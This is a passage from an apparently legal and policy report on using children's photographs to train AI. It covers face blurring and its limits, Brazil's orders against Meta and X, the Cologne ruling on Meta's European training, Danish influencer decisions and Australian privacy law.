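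Ordinary blurring does not hide a face completely. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes a neural network trained on black-and-white faces blurred with YouTube's tool. The network picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with one time in 40 for guessing. Someone searching the whole internet would do far worse. But a pupil trying to work out which of 30 classmates is in a picture faces a problem of about this size, and already has photographs of them to train on.

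In draft guidance of July 2019 on security cameras, the European Data Protection Board treated blurred footage as erased if nobody could later recover what the blur had hidden, according to a summary in the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Conducting Video Surveillance* (2019). A shop that blurs its only recording can meet that condition, but CommonPool cannot because each entry includes the address of the unblurred original, which anyone can open.

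ImageNet's blurred version is a closer case, since its users receive the altered pictures. But the originals came from the web, and many are presumably still there. A reverse image search can use the unblurred background to find the original. Prabhu and Birhane showed how easily the people pictured can then be identified. They used commercial face search sites to match people in ImageNet, including teachers and professors, to their real identities.

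Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool remains personal data under the GDPR, and on these facts they are right. They also argue that a regulator could treat partial blurring as proof that the builder knew of the risk. That seems too harsh, since it would reward builders who do nothing. Blurring is better understood as a safeguard under the GDPR than as a way to avoid it. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board included masking personal data among the measures that can help a developer who relies on legitimate interests, which requires a balancing test. A developer who also deletes names and location data has a much better case in that test than one who only blurs faces.

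Blurring a face may itself need a legal ground. A dataset builder must first download the picture and find the face, and both steps count as processing personal data under the GDPR. In Illinois, finding the face might require written consent, as Yew and Xiang noted.

### Tasks that need the face

Blurring suits systems that recognize objects, scenes or whole bodies. The self-driving dataset nuScenes has blurred faces and number plates, since a car has to react to a child in the road whether or not the child's face is visible. Software that checks infants' movements for signs of developmental disorders could probably work with blurred faces too.

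Blurring removes the facial detail needed to train software that recognises faces or estimates age. Gadre and colleagues warn that it may also harm models that have to produce faces. An image generator trained only on pictures of children with blurred faces would learn to produce children with blurred faces.

Yang and colleagues trained models on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces, then taught them to spot facial features such as smiles and glasses. Most did about as well as models first trained on the original pictures, but the second stage used 5,000 unblurred celebrity portraits. Developers can therefore train with fewer visible faces, which makes it more realistic to ask for permission, but they still need some.

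Newer methods replace the face instead of hiding it. Kung and colleagues published two in 2025. For *Face Anonymization Made Simple*, they trained an image generator to redraw a face as a different person's while keeping the expression and the head and eye direction. They reported better results than earlier methods on hiding identity, preserving those features and image quality. *NullFace* needs no extra training. It works backwards from a photograph to the random noise from which an existing generator could have produced it, then regenerates the picture with an altered numerical description of the person's identity.

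Redrawing faces instead of blurring them may stop a generator from producing blurred faces, but most of the legal difficulties remain. The software can replace only the faces that a detector has found, so the small faces that SCRFD missed would stay unchanged. The caption, the clothes and the original web page would also stay the same. *NullFace* has to compute a description of the real face to alter it, and an Illinois court could well regard that as a scan of face geometry. Redrawn faces also would not help researchers who look for signs of a genetic condition in a child's features, because the redrawing could erase those signs.

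## Brazil's orders against Meta and X

In 2024 Brazil's data protection regulator, the ANPD, ordered Meta and X to stop training AI on the data of users under 18. It relied on a rule, absent from the GDPR, that anyone who uses a minor's data must do so in the minor's best interests.

### Article 14 and parental consent

The rule is in Article 14 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and protects both children (under 12) and adolescents (12 to 17). For children only, a further paragraph requires specific and prominent consent from a parent or guardian. Without that consent, a company may collect a child's data only to protect the child or to contact the parents. If it collects the data to contact the parents, it may use them only once and may not store them. In either case, it may not pass the data to anyone else without consent.

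The text is unclear on whether consent is the only legal ground for using a child's data or one of several. The ANPD asked for public comments in 2022, and in *Voto nº 12/2023/DIR/AS/ANPD*, Sabbat (2023) set out three possible readings for his fellow directors. The table applies each reading to a photograph that a developer has scraped without asking anyone.

| Reading of Article 14 | Picture of a six-year-old | Picture of a fifteen-year-old |
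|---|---|---|
| Parental consent is the only ground for children | Unlawful without a parent's consent | Any of the law's general grounds, if the use is in the adolescent's best interests |
| Minors' data count as sensitive data | Consent, or one of a short list of grounds that excludes legitimate interests | The same |
| Any ground in the law may serve | Legitimate interests possible, if the child's best interests prevail | The same |

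Sabbat rejected the consent-only reading because a parent's refusal can harm the child. If a school could handle a pupil's data only with consent, for example, parents could keep their child out of school by refusing. He also thought that constant requests would wear parents down and give them an illusion of control, since companies know far more than parents do about how data are used. He rejected the second reading because the law's list of sensitive data does not include age.

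The directors unanimously adopted the third reading in May 2023. The draft required only that companies observe the minor's best interests, and Sabbat added that those interests must prevail. The ANPD also kept the power to rule out certain legal grounds in particular situations. The interpretation binds the ANPD, but a court could read Article 14 differently.

Human Rights Watch still holds the stricter view. Its *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI* (2024) states that anyone using children's data needs a parent's consent as well as a use in the child's best interests. This view has some support, since the paragraph on consent is worded as a requirement and the congressional committee that reported on the bill understood it that way. But the paragraph does not cover adolescents, whom Human Rights Watch also counts as children. Even on the strict reading, a developer would not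 need parental consent for the pictures of teenagers at a carnival that the organisation found in LAION-5B.

The school example is a good argument against requiring consent for everything, but it does little to justify training on scraped photographs, because no child loses a school place when a developer has to ask a parent first. Under the ANPD's reading, a developer without consent must show that the training serves the child's interests. A company building software to detect a childhood disease might be able to show this if a benefit to children in general is enough, which the ANPD's wording leaves open. The maker of a general chatbot would find it much harder.

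### The suspension of Meta's training

Meta changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train AI on public posts from its platforms. The ANPD suspended the change on 2 July. According to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*, the order covered all of Meta's products and the data of people who did not use them. Meta called the order a "setback for innovation".

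The ANPD set a daily fine of R$50,000 (about US$9,000) for non-compliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*. A full year of non-compliance would have cost Meta R$18.25 million, a small sum for the company.

Meta had relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The ANPD objected that posts, pictures and videos can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality. The LGPD treats such data as sensitive and does not allow companies to use them on the basis of legitimate interests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* gives the fullest English account of this reasoning. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), which supports the order, quotes the director Miriam Wimmer as finding "strong indications" that legitimate interests did not apply.

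The ANPD thought Meta had to respect its users' reasonable expectations even where no sensitive data was involved. Users had posted to keep in touch with family and friends, in some cases long before the policy changed. Meta had told its European users about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only by reading the policy. They also had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form, which worried the ANPD more because many users were minors.

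The ANPD held that a company must carry out and document a balancing test before it can rely on legitimate interests to use minors' data. The company has to record what it considered the minors' best interests to be and how it weighed them against its own. It also has to show that the use does not affect minors' rights disproportionately or expose them to excessive risk. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children or adolescents, and included no measures to reduce the risks to them.

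Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the ANPD upheld the suspension because Meta had proposed safeguards without giving dates for them or evidence that they were in place. It gave Meta five more working days to present a plan and certify that it had stopped the training.

On 30 August the ANPD accepted Meta's plan and lifted the suspension for adults. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began, and to provide a simpler opt-out form that people without accounts could also use. It would replace identifying details with codes in the first stage of training and guard against attempts to re-identify people. According to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024), the notices began on 3 September.

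The ban stayed in place for people under 18. According to Digital Policy Alert (2024), a service that tracks technology regulation, Meta committed not to use data "from accounts of minors under the age of eighteen". The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the decision gave no details of how Meta would do this. The decision also did not settle whether Meta had already trained on minors' data before the suspension, or what would happen to those data if it had. The ANPD postponed deciding whether legitimate interests can justify AI training at all until its inspection of Meta ends.

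### The order against X

In July 2024 a user of X noticed that the company had, without notice, turned on a setting for everyone that let it train its chatbot Grok on their posts. The ANPD opened an inspection that month. In the autumn X announced a new privacy policy, effective 15 November, that also let it share posts with other companies for AI training. The ANPD responded by warning publicly that it might take further measures (Agência Brasil, 2024).

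The ANPD issued its order against X in December 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data* (2024), whose title mistakenly names Meta, dates the order to 13 December. Human Rights Watch and Campos Thomaz Advogados' *Newsletter (#001/2025) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both give 16 December. The 13th was a Friday and the 16th the following Monday, so the ANPD probably signed the order on the Friday and published it on the Monday.

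X had five working days to stop using the data of anyone under 18 to train generative AI, and could no longer share those data with other companies for that purpose. It had to turn off the data-sharing option in minors' accounts and announce the restriction in its privacy policy or help pages. Within ten working days, it had to remove wording that let it use Brazilians' data "for any purpose".

The ANPD also asked X whether its balancing test and privacy risk assessment applied to Brazil, because both documents referred only to the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. Meanwhile, X could keep training on adults' posts. With Meta, the ANPD had stopped all the training and then let it resume on adults' data, but with X it stopped only the training on minors' data.

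### Neither case has led to a fine

Neither inspection appears to have ended in a final decision. ANPD (2025) was still handling requests from Idec, a consumer group, and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, to take part in the Meta case. In a technical note of January 2026, ANPD (2026) described the inspection of X's training as separate from the case it was about to open.

The new case concerned people using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. When ANPD staff tested Grok with photographs of a colleague, it altered the clothing to make the pictures sexual. X had earlier told the ANPD that the risks to people's data were minimal, but the safeguards it described covered only text. According to the note, people who post ordinary pictures do not do so to supply material for sexual images, so that use is not lawful just because a picture is public. This reasoning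 also bears on training.

Neither company had paid a fine by late August 2026. According to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data protection watchdog fines TikTok* (2026), the ANPD had imposed R$14,400 in fines before that week, all on one small telemarketing firm in 2023. It therefore had not imposed a daily fine on Meta.

The ANPD then fined ByteDance, TikTok's owner, R$153.8 million. The LGPD caps fines at R$50 million per infraction, and the ANPD counted five. The case was about accounts and browsing, not AI training, and ByteDance could still appeal. But the reasoning in the ANPD's *Relatório de Instrução (Pub) nº 2/2026/CGS/SFI* (2026) could also apply to training. TikTok had relied on its contract with users, and the ANPD held that an adolescent cannot validly enter such a contract without a parent's help. By the same logic, Meta could not make its training lawful by adding it to terms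 that a fourteen-year-old accepts alone.

*Despacho Decisório nº 27/2026/CGS/SFI* (ANPD, 2026) requires ByteDance to delete the data of users aged 13 to 17 whose accounts it does not bring into compliance within 60 working days. ByteDance must also tell any company it shared those data with to delete them, and must prove both steps with system records. Each failure carries a daily fine of about R$137,000, nearly three times the fine in the Meta order. The ByteDance order covers personal data but does not mention models trained on them, unlike the American orders against Everalbum and WW.

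The TikTok case also suggests how long the others may take. The ANPD received the complaint in March 2021, opened penalty proceedings in November 2024 and imposed the fine in August 2026, almost five and a half years after the complaint. At that pace, the Meta and X cases would end in late 2029. The ANPD may now work faster, since it became a regulatory agency in September 2025 and is due to gain 200 specialist posts.

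### The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent

Law 15.211 of September 2025, the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, took effect in March 2026 and gave the ANPD a second set of rules to enforce. It covers digital products and services aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them, including most social networks and chatbots. The ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026) lists parental supervision, age checks, games and advertising among the law's subjects. Companies must also build in protection against sexual exploitation from the design stage, assess risks continuously, and detect and respond to abuse.

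A service with more than a million registered minors in Brazil must publish a report twice a year. The first was due by 17 September 2026 and had to cover topics including complaints, content moderation, privacy measures and ways of obtaining parental consent (Baker McKenzie, 2026). These reports could show how Meta and X keep minors' posts out of training, although the ANPD's minimum contents do not specifically require this information.

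The penalties range from a warning to a ban on the service. Fines can reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, compared with 2% under the LGPD, but the ceiling is usually read as R$50 million per infraction, as it was under the LGPD. The largest companies would therefore face no larger fine per infraction than before, and suspension is the more serious threat to them. In August 2026 the ANPD ordered Discord, a chat platform, to suspend livestreaming, according to *Understanding Brazil’s $29.7 Million TikTok Fine Over Children’s Data* (Dias, 2026).

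The Statute has no general rule on training data. It regulates how a service treats the minors who use it, and a child whose photograph is in a dataset may not use any such service. One provision does limit training by allowing companies to use data collected for checking a minor's age only for that check, so a company could not reuse a teenager's selfie to train another model. For other photographs, Article 14 of the LGPD remains the main rule.

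The ANPD's first broad review under the Statute has the same emphasis. MLex's *Brazil’s ANPD begins monitoring digital platforms, AI tools, app stores* (2026) lists 22 services, including Instagram, X, ChatGPT and Meta AI. The duties under review include complaint channels, moderation and default settings.

### What excluding minors' accounts leaves in

The orders protect fairly well the pictures that minors choose to post under their true age. A sixteen-year-old who gives her true age on Instagram can post a selfie without Meta training on it, and neither she nor her parents have to fill in a form. Such pictures often come with captions and comments that reveal a good deal about the minors.

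The protection depends on the age the company has on record, so a ten-year-old who enters a false birth year counts as an adult until someone notices. By then, the company may already have trained on the child's pictures. TikTok told the ANPD that it had removed about 7.75 million children's accounts in Brazil in the twelve months to September 2023, and the ANPD found that asking users to state their own age was not enough. Neither Meta's plan nor the order against X appears to require a better age check before training. The Digital Statute's rules on age checks may therefore do more than the orders to keep these pictures out of training data.

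Pictures of children in adults' accounts are a larger gap. If the mother of the six-year-old lived in Recife and posted the birthday picture publicly on Instagram, Meta could train on it unless she refused, because the account would be an adult's. The wording of the decision might allow a stricter result, since the Future of Privacy Forum describes the remaining ban as covering data from individuals under 18, which would include the girl. But Meta's commitment, as Digital Policy Alert reports it, concerns minors' accounts, and the practical step the ANPD required of X was also a setting in minors' accounts. Neither company appears to have had to look for children in other people's posts, a problem that regulators in Europe and Australia have also faced.

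Article 14 of the LGPD protects a minor's data no matter who posts it, so the gap in coverage of adults' posts comes from how the ANPD framed its orders. The ANPD could still address those posts when it decides the two cases.

The orders did not cover scraped datasets either. X may not give minors' posts to other AI developers, but scrapers can still copy public pages without X's help. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the first Meta decision did not address whether public data from Meta's own platforms should be treated differently from public data collected elsewhere. The LGPD could in principle apply to a foreign dataset builder such as LAION, because it covers data collected from people who are in Brazil at the time, but the ANPD does not appear to have brought such a case.

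## Photographs posted by parents: Meta's training in Europe and Australia

Meta leaves minors' accounts out of its AI training in Europe and Australia, as it does in Brazil, and trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram accounts whose owners are at least 18. This leaves the same gap for younger children, whose pictures are posted by adults. Neither site accepts users under 13, so a six-year-old has no account of her own, and pictures of her are in the accounts of her parents, relatives, school and sports club.

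### The legitimate interests test

Meta relied on legitimate interests instead of asking its European users for consent, which requires a company to pass a three-step test. The fullest account of how the test applies to AI is Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board adopted on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish regulator leads the supervision of Meta for the whole EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin.

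The company must first have a lawful interest that it can state clearly and that is real, not speculative. Most developers can meet this requirement. Commercial interests count, and one of the Board's examples is a chatbot that helps users.

The use of the data must also be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. The Board told regulators to ask whether the developer could use less personal data, or anonymised or synthetic data.

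The last step is balancing, which checks that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider the kind of data, how its use could affect people, and whether people could reasonably expect that use. A company that would fail this test can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. It might remove names, filter out certain sources, or let people object without giving a reason before training starts.

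Article 6 of the GDPR specifically mentions children in the balancing step. The GDPR does not define a child, but the Irish regulator treats everyone under 18 as one. In draft guidelines of October 2024, the Board said that a child's interests should generally prevail when they conflict with a company's. A company can still argue that there is hardly any conflict because its use of a picture does the child no harm. Meta won in Germany largely on an argument of that kind.

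The opinion does not decide whether any particular company passes the test. It lists the measures regulators may take when a developer has trained a model unlawfully, up to ordering the developer to erase the model. Such an order would be the European counterpart of the American deletion orders.

### The pause in 2024 and the restart in 2025

Meta told the Irish regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train on adult users' public posts, and on 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in eleven EU countries. After the Irish regulator also raised concerns, Meta postponed the training. Meta restarted it in Britain that September with a simpler way to object. The British regulator said it had not approved the training and would monitor it.

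After the Board adopted its opinion, Meta took a revised plan to the Irish regulator, which collected comments from its counterparts in other countries and recommended changes. Meta improved its notices and its objection form, gave users about six weeks to decide, and promised to remove identifying details from the data. The regulator chose not to prohibit the training, though it did not formally approve the plan. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

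Meta announced the new start date, 27 May 2025, on 14 April. The training data would include profile pictures, photographs and videos with the information attached to them, comments, posts in public groups, and users' exchanges with Meta's AI. The notice to users, which PPC Land (2025) published in English translation as part of a court judgment, covered "all the public information you've shared in Meta products since you created your account". If the mother of the six-year-old had publicly posted a photograph of an older child's first birthday on Facebook in 2010, that photograph was included too.

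Read literally, the notice also covers posts that adult users made as minors. Someone who opened an account at 14 becomes an adult user at 18, and the account then holds four years of public pictures posted by a minor.

The regulator in Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, tried to go further than the Irish regulator. It opened urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training on the data of people in Germany for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). After Meta won in court, the Hamburg regulator dropped the proceedings on 27 May for the sake of a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day.

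### The Cologne judgment

On 12 May 2025 Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta's training. The court heard the case on 22 May and ruled for Meta the next day. Because the application was urgent, the judges made only a summary review, and Meta had to show that its account of the facts was more likely than not to be true. Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment.

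The judges readily accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in offering an assistant that knew regional customs and could answer questions, help plan a holiday, draft texts and create images.

On necessity, the consumer organisation argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or only people's exchanges with its AI. The court found no sufficiently reliable alternative. The organisation also argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The court refused to require this because the Board had accepted that legitimate interests could support AI training, and a requirement nobody could meet would make that acceptance meaningless.

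This practical answer matters a good deal for children, because a company that has to show only that it needs a very large amount of regional data does not have to show that it needs the pictures of children in that data. A chatbot can probably learn how Germans celebrate birthdays, for example, without seeing the faces of German six-year-olds.

The balancing depended on what users could have expected and how badly the training could affect them. The court held that users had to expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. The Hamburg regulator favoured 27 May 2025. A mother who posted a birthday picture before 26 June 2024 had no reason to expect this use of it. The court thought she had enough protection because she could object or make her posts private.

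The court rated the likely harm as low. Anyone could already see the posts and find them through search engines, so training would not expose them to a new audience. The judges accepted that a model can memorise personal data and that removing it later is difficult, but they thought a detail that appeared only once would probably be lost in the mass of data. Meta removed some identifying details, though both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous. The interests the court weighed against the harm included the EU's ambition, declared in the recitals of the AI Act, to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

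The judges recognised that the data would include "Kinderfotos" (photographs of children), because adults, schools and nurseries post information about minors. They said they had taken the protection of minors into account even though Meta had measures for leaving such data out. They also conceded that people who appear in someone else's account cannot prevent the training themselves, but held that Meta's interest prevailed for this group too, because the risk of actual harm was low.

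The main reasons for that conclusion would apply equally to a photograph of an adult, so it is hard to tell how much extra weight the children's interests received, although Article 6 requires some.

### Sensitive pictures of other people

The judgment is weaker on sensitive data. The court accepted that Meta's training data would contain data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects, such as information about health and religion. Meta relied on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The court applied this exception to users who post about their own lives but not to other people in their posts, such as a boy whose mother posts a picture of him in a hospital bed.

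That should have made the picture unlawful to use. The court avoided this result by holding that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to take the data out of the post or the training dataset. It borrowed the idea from a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that search engines must remove links to sensitive pages when someone asks. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges were not entirely sure about this. They left open whether a court hearing the full case should refer the question to the Court of Justice.

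The comparison with search engines does not fit well. A search engine can end the harm by removing a link the day after a request, but a developer cannot easily remove a picture from a trained model, as the Cologne judges themselves acknowledged. A small child cannot request removal, and if a neighbour or a nursery posted the picture, the parents may not know to ask.

### What critics and defenders make of it

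The judgment cannot be appealed further in the urgent proceedings, according to the German law firm Loschelder (2025). But it does not bind other courts, and for that reason a Mondaq commentary, *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks*, called it preliminary. The commentary also predicted criticism of the finding that Meta's interest prevailed even for minors' data.

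The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and in line with the views of the Irish regulator and the Board. Pesch (2025), a German law professor, disagreed in *AI hot mess*, arguing that the court had relied too heavily on a one-page press release. The Irish regulator had issued it the night before the hearing to say that Meta had made significant improvements, and it cited no article of the GDPR. Pesch also objected that the court had relied on statements from a Meta manager that did not formally count as sworn evidence.

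Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the consumer organisation's side. According to them, the court reversed the view it had given during six hours of argument. The three-page published minutes do not settle whether it did.

Pesch is right about the press release. The Irish regulator had decided not to stop the training for the time being, which is different from finding it lawful, and the judgment uses the word "bislang" (so far). But a better-documented hearing may not have changed the result. The Hamburg regulator, who had serious doubts about the plan, agreed that legitimate interests could justify AI training in principle and that users who posted after the announcement had to expect it. When the judges asked, he said this applied to pictures as well.

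A second German case ended without a ruling on the substance. The Dutch foundation SOMI applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025, a month after the training began, and the court dismissed the application in August because the matter was no longer urgent. In its judgment, quoted in PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*, the court nevertheless acknowledged that the training uses the data of children who appear in adults' posts, whether or not the children or their parents agreed.

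### Whether a parent can object for a child

Of Meta's safeguards, the Cologne court relied most on the objection form. Users can reach it from Meta's privacy pages, and Meta also pointed to it in emails and in-app notices. The form lets users object to Meta's use of "your public information" and of their exchanges with its AI. An objection applies to one account and to future training. Meta told the court that it would exclude objectors' data from later rounds of training, so that what a model had already learned from them would gradually fade.

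A parent can use the form to object for her own account, including the pictures of her children in it, but not for pictures in anyone else's account. The table shows how this applies to copies of the birthday picture in five places.

| Where the picture is | Does Meta train on it? | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's public account | Yes | The mother, by objecting or making the picture private |
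| An aunt's public account | Yes | Only the aunt, in the same ways |
| The public page of a school or nursery | Yes | Only the school, by making the picture private, because the form is not open to institutions |
| The mother's private account | No | No objection needed |
| A private message to the grandparents | No, unless someone in the chat shares it with Meta's AI | The people in the chat |

The Cologne court itself described these gaps. Schools are perhaps the most serious gap, since they post many pictures of children and cannot object even if every parent wants them to.

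Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to any use of their personal data based on legitimate interests, with or without Meta's objection form. A parent can normally object for a young child. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A mother could write to Meta about a picture of her child on her sister's page, but she would have to know it was there, and Meta would have to find it in the training data.

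### The Irish regulator in 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has continued to work mainly through talks with companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which it tries to influence products before launch. In a summary of the report, the Data Protection Commission (2026) counted about 180 AI products and services and named Meta, Google, OpenAI, TikTok and X among the companies. Most of the talks ended in recommendations.

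The report has a section on AI and children, and the regulator lists the protection of children among the areas where it secured significant improvements. Its definition of a legitimate interests assessment repeats the wording about children in Article 6. A parent still cannot tell from this whether Meta's assessment applied that wording, because companies do not have to publish their assessments.

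The Data Protection Commission took a firmer line on private messages. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, concerns programs that act for a user and may connect to the user's email or messaging accounts. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this way, but agreed not to after the regulator told them it would breach the GDPR. The commitment should cover the photographs that parents send to grandparents, which are probably more intimate than the ones they post publicly.

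One of the regulator's reasons was that the other people in a conversation would probably not know that an agent was reading it. A child in an aunt's public post does not know about the training either, but for public posts the regulator reminded people that they can opt out. Treating public posts differently is defensible for the person who posts, since publishing a picture changes what that person can expect, but it is harder to defend for the child, who did not publish anything.

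The regulator has also paid for a campaign to persuade parents to post less. The campaign had drawn more than 150 million views worldwide, according to the Irish Times' *DPC spends €615,000 warning parents about sharing their children's details online* (2026). An internal paper gave the misuse of children's pictures, including through AI, as a reason for the campaign. Like LAION's advice to parents, the campaign does not help with pictures that schools post or that Meta has already used.

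### Two Danish influencers

In late 2026 the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, applied the same legal test to parents. It ordered two influencers, who earn money from their social media profiles, to remove pictures and videos of their own children by 29 January 2027 (*To influencere skal fjerne indhold med deres børn*, 2026). In both cases the other parent, who shared custody, had complained.

These decisions do not affect most parents, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or family activity. The influencers' profiles were public, had many followers and served a business, so Datatilsynet applied the GDPR to all posts showing the children, including unpaid ones.

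Datatilsynet held that the influencers could not rely on consent, because each had a commercial interest in agreeing on the child's behalf and the consent was therefore not freely given. It added that the other parent's agreement would not have changed the result. This reasoning could matter for developers who pay parents for pictures of their children, although a parent who accepts a single modest fee has less at stake than one who earns a living from the posts.

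The influencers could not rely on legitimate interests either. Datatilsynet accepted that running the business was a legitimate interest, but neither influencer had shown that it was necessary to include the children, or that there was a weighty reason that could override the children's interest in avoiding unnecessary exposure. Datatilsynet wrote that a child's interests normally come first when they conflict with a company's.

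The Cologne court asked whether Meta needed a large body of posts, while Datatilsynet, the Danish regulator, asked whether influencers needed to include children in theirs. If a regulator asked Meta the same question about children, the company would have to explain what its assistant gains from pictures of them that it could not learn from other posts. An important difference is that an influencer's post shows a child to thousands of followers, and training on the post does not. This makes the balancing test easier for Meta, but it does not help with the separate necessity test, which the company has to pass first.

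The orders also cover pictures in which the child has her back to the camera or her face is blurred, because the setting or the caption usually still identifies her. This supports the view that blurring alone does not remove a photograph from the GDPR's scope.

The first of the two cases took only about fourteen weeks. According to Datatilsynet's *To influencere skal fjerne indhold med deres børn (influencer 1)* (2026), the parent complained on 18 August 2026, and the decision is dated 27 November. But the orders bind only the influencers. If the posts were on public Facebook or Instagram accounts, Meta may have already trained on them, and taking them down will not change the models.

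### What the EU reform would change

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments still before the European Parliament, would write AI training into the GDPR as a possible legitimate interest. This would settle a point that Meta has already won in court in Cologne and that the Board accepted in 2024. The amendments would probably keep the extra weight that the GDPR gives to children's interests, and the Commission's original draft repeated the wording about children.

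Another part of the Commission's draft could matter more. It proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training dataset despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove such data on finding them or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing them. Courts would then not need the Cologne judges' theory that the prohibition applies only after a request. Meta could lawfully use the hospital picture if it had made a reasonable effort to filter such pictures out, and the burden would at least shift from the child's parents to the company.

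### Australia

Australians have had fewer ways than Europeans to keep their pictures out of Meta's training. At a Senate committee hearing on AI in September 2024, the Greens senator David Shoebridge said to Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy director, that Meta had taken every photograph and text Australians had posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless they had set the posts to private. She answered, "Correct." She said Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18, but when the Labor senator Tony Sheldon asked about pictures of his children on his own account, she accepted that Meta would use them.

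Meta did not offer Australians the objection form it had offered Europeans, and Claybaugh attributed the difference to European law. Australia's Privacy Act gives people no general right to object to a company's use of their personal information. It has no legitimate interests ground either, so no Australian rule requires Meta to weigh its interest against a child's. A company may normally use information for a new purpose if the person consents, or if the new purpose is related to the original one and the person would reasonably expect the new use. For sensitive information, the new purpose must be directly related to the original one.

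The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces the Act, published guidance on training generative AI in October 2024. It warned developers not to assume they may train on information merely because it is public. It advised companies to get consent before training on information they already hold, unless they can clearly show that people would expect the use and that its purpose is related to the original one. It also advised them to give people a meaningful way to opt out. The guidance is not binding, but the test it applies is law. A parent who posted a baby picture in 2007 could not have expected it to train an image generator. On this point Australian law is arguably stricter than the Cologne judgment, which allowed the objection form to make up for the fact that users would not have expected the training.

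The Children's Online Privacy Code may add more specific duties. Parliament ordered the code in 2024, and the OAIC published a draft on 31 March 2026. The law requires the OAIC to register the final version by 10 December 2026, but it does not appear to have published that version by 5 December. *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy exposure draft* (2026), by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, notes that the draft set no start date for the duties.

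The draft code defines a child as anyone under 18 and covers social media, messaging and other online services that children are likely to use. TheLawyerMag's *OAIC publishes Children's Online Privacy Code draft* reports that the draft also covers services that primarily concern children's activities, and that its central standard is the best interests of the child. DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children's Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026) quotes "family photo sharing applications" and "internet-connected baby monitors" as examples of services the OAIC intends to include.

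The draft code's examples, which include baby monitors, are promising for pictures that parents post, because a baby monitor's user is an adult but the information is about the child. The code governs how services handle children's personal information, which includes pictures of a child in anyone's account. The draft is therefore broader than the American children's rule, which covers only what a service collects from a child. Whether the code will restrict Meta's training on parents' posts depends on how the final text applies the best interests standard to a platform that reuses pictures for its own purposes.

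The code is separate from Australia's minimum age for social media accounts, which has kept people under 16 off the main platforms since December 2025. That law removes children's accounts but not their pictures, and it may leave a larger share of those pictures held by adults and schools. According to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports in the first three months of 2026 about anonymous accounts that targeted schools and their staff with images from school websites and social media. In July the regulator urged schools to review how they share pictures. Some of the Australian photographs in LAION-5B also came from schools.

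### No fine so far

No European or Australian regulator appears to have fined anyone specifically for training on children's photographs. Ireland has imposed large fines over children's data, including €405 million on Instagram in 2022 and €345 million on TikTok in 2023, but those cases concerned how the platforms treated children's own accounts, such as making them public by default. In its 2025 inquiries the Irish regulator imposed more than €530 million in fines, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'*, but nearly all of that was a single fine on TikTok for sending data to China. The Danish decisions contain criticism and an order but no fine.

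The closest case on AI training came from Italy, where the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal ground and partly for failing to check users' ages. The case was not about photographs, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

In Australia, a serious breach of the Privacy Act can cost a company A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained or 30% of its turnover for the period, whichever is greatest. A court first imposed a penalty under the Act in October 2025, when it ordered a pathology company to pay A$5.8 million for a data breach. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices under new powers. These notices cover narrow, mostly administrative faults such as an inadequate privacy policy, so the OAIC would need to go to court to seek a penalty for the training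 itself.

Meta could still face a European case. Pesch's two sources from the Cologne hearing said the Irish regulator planned to open proceedings over the training, though not before October 2025, when Meta's report on its safeguards was due. The regulator does not appear to have announced any proceedings.

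## Age estimation systems, which need children's faces

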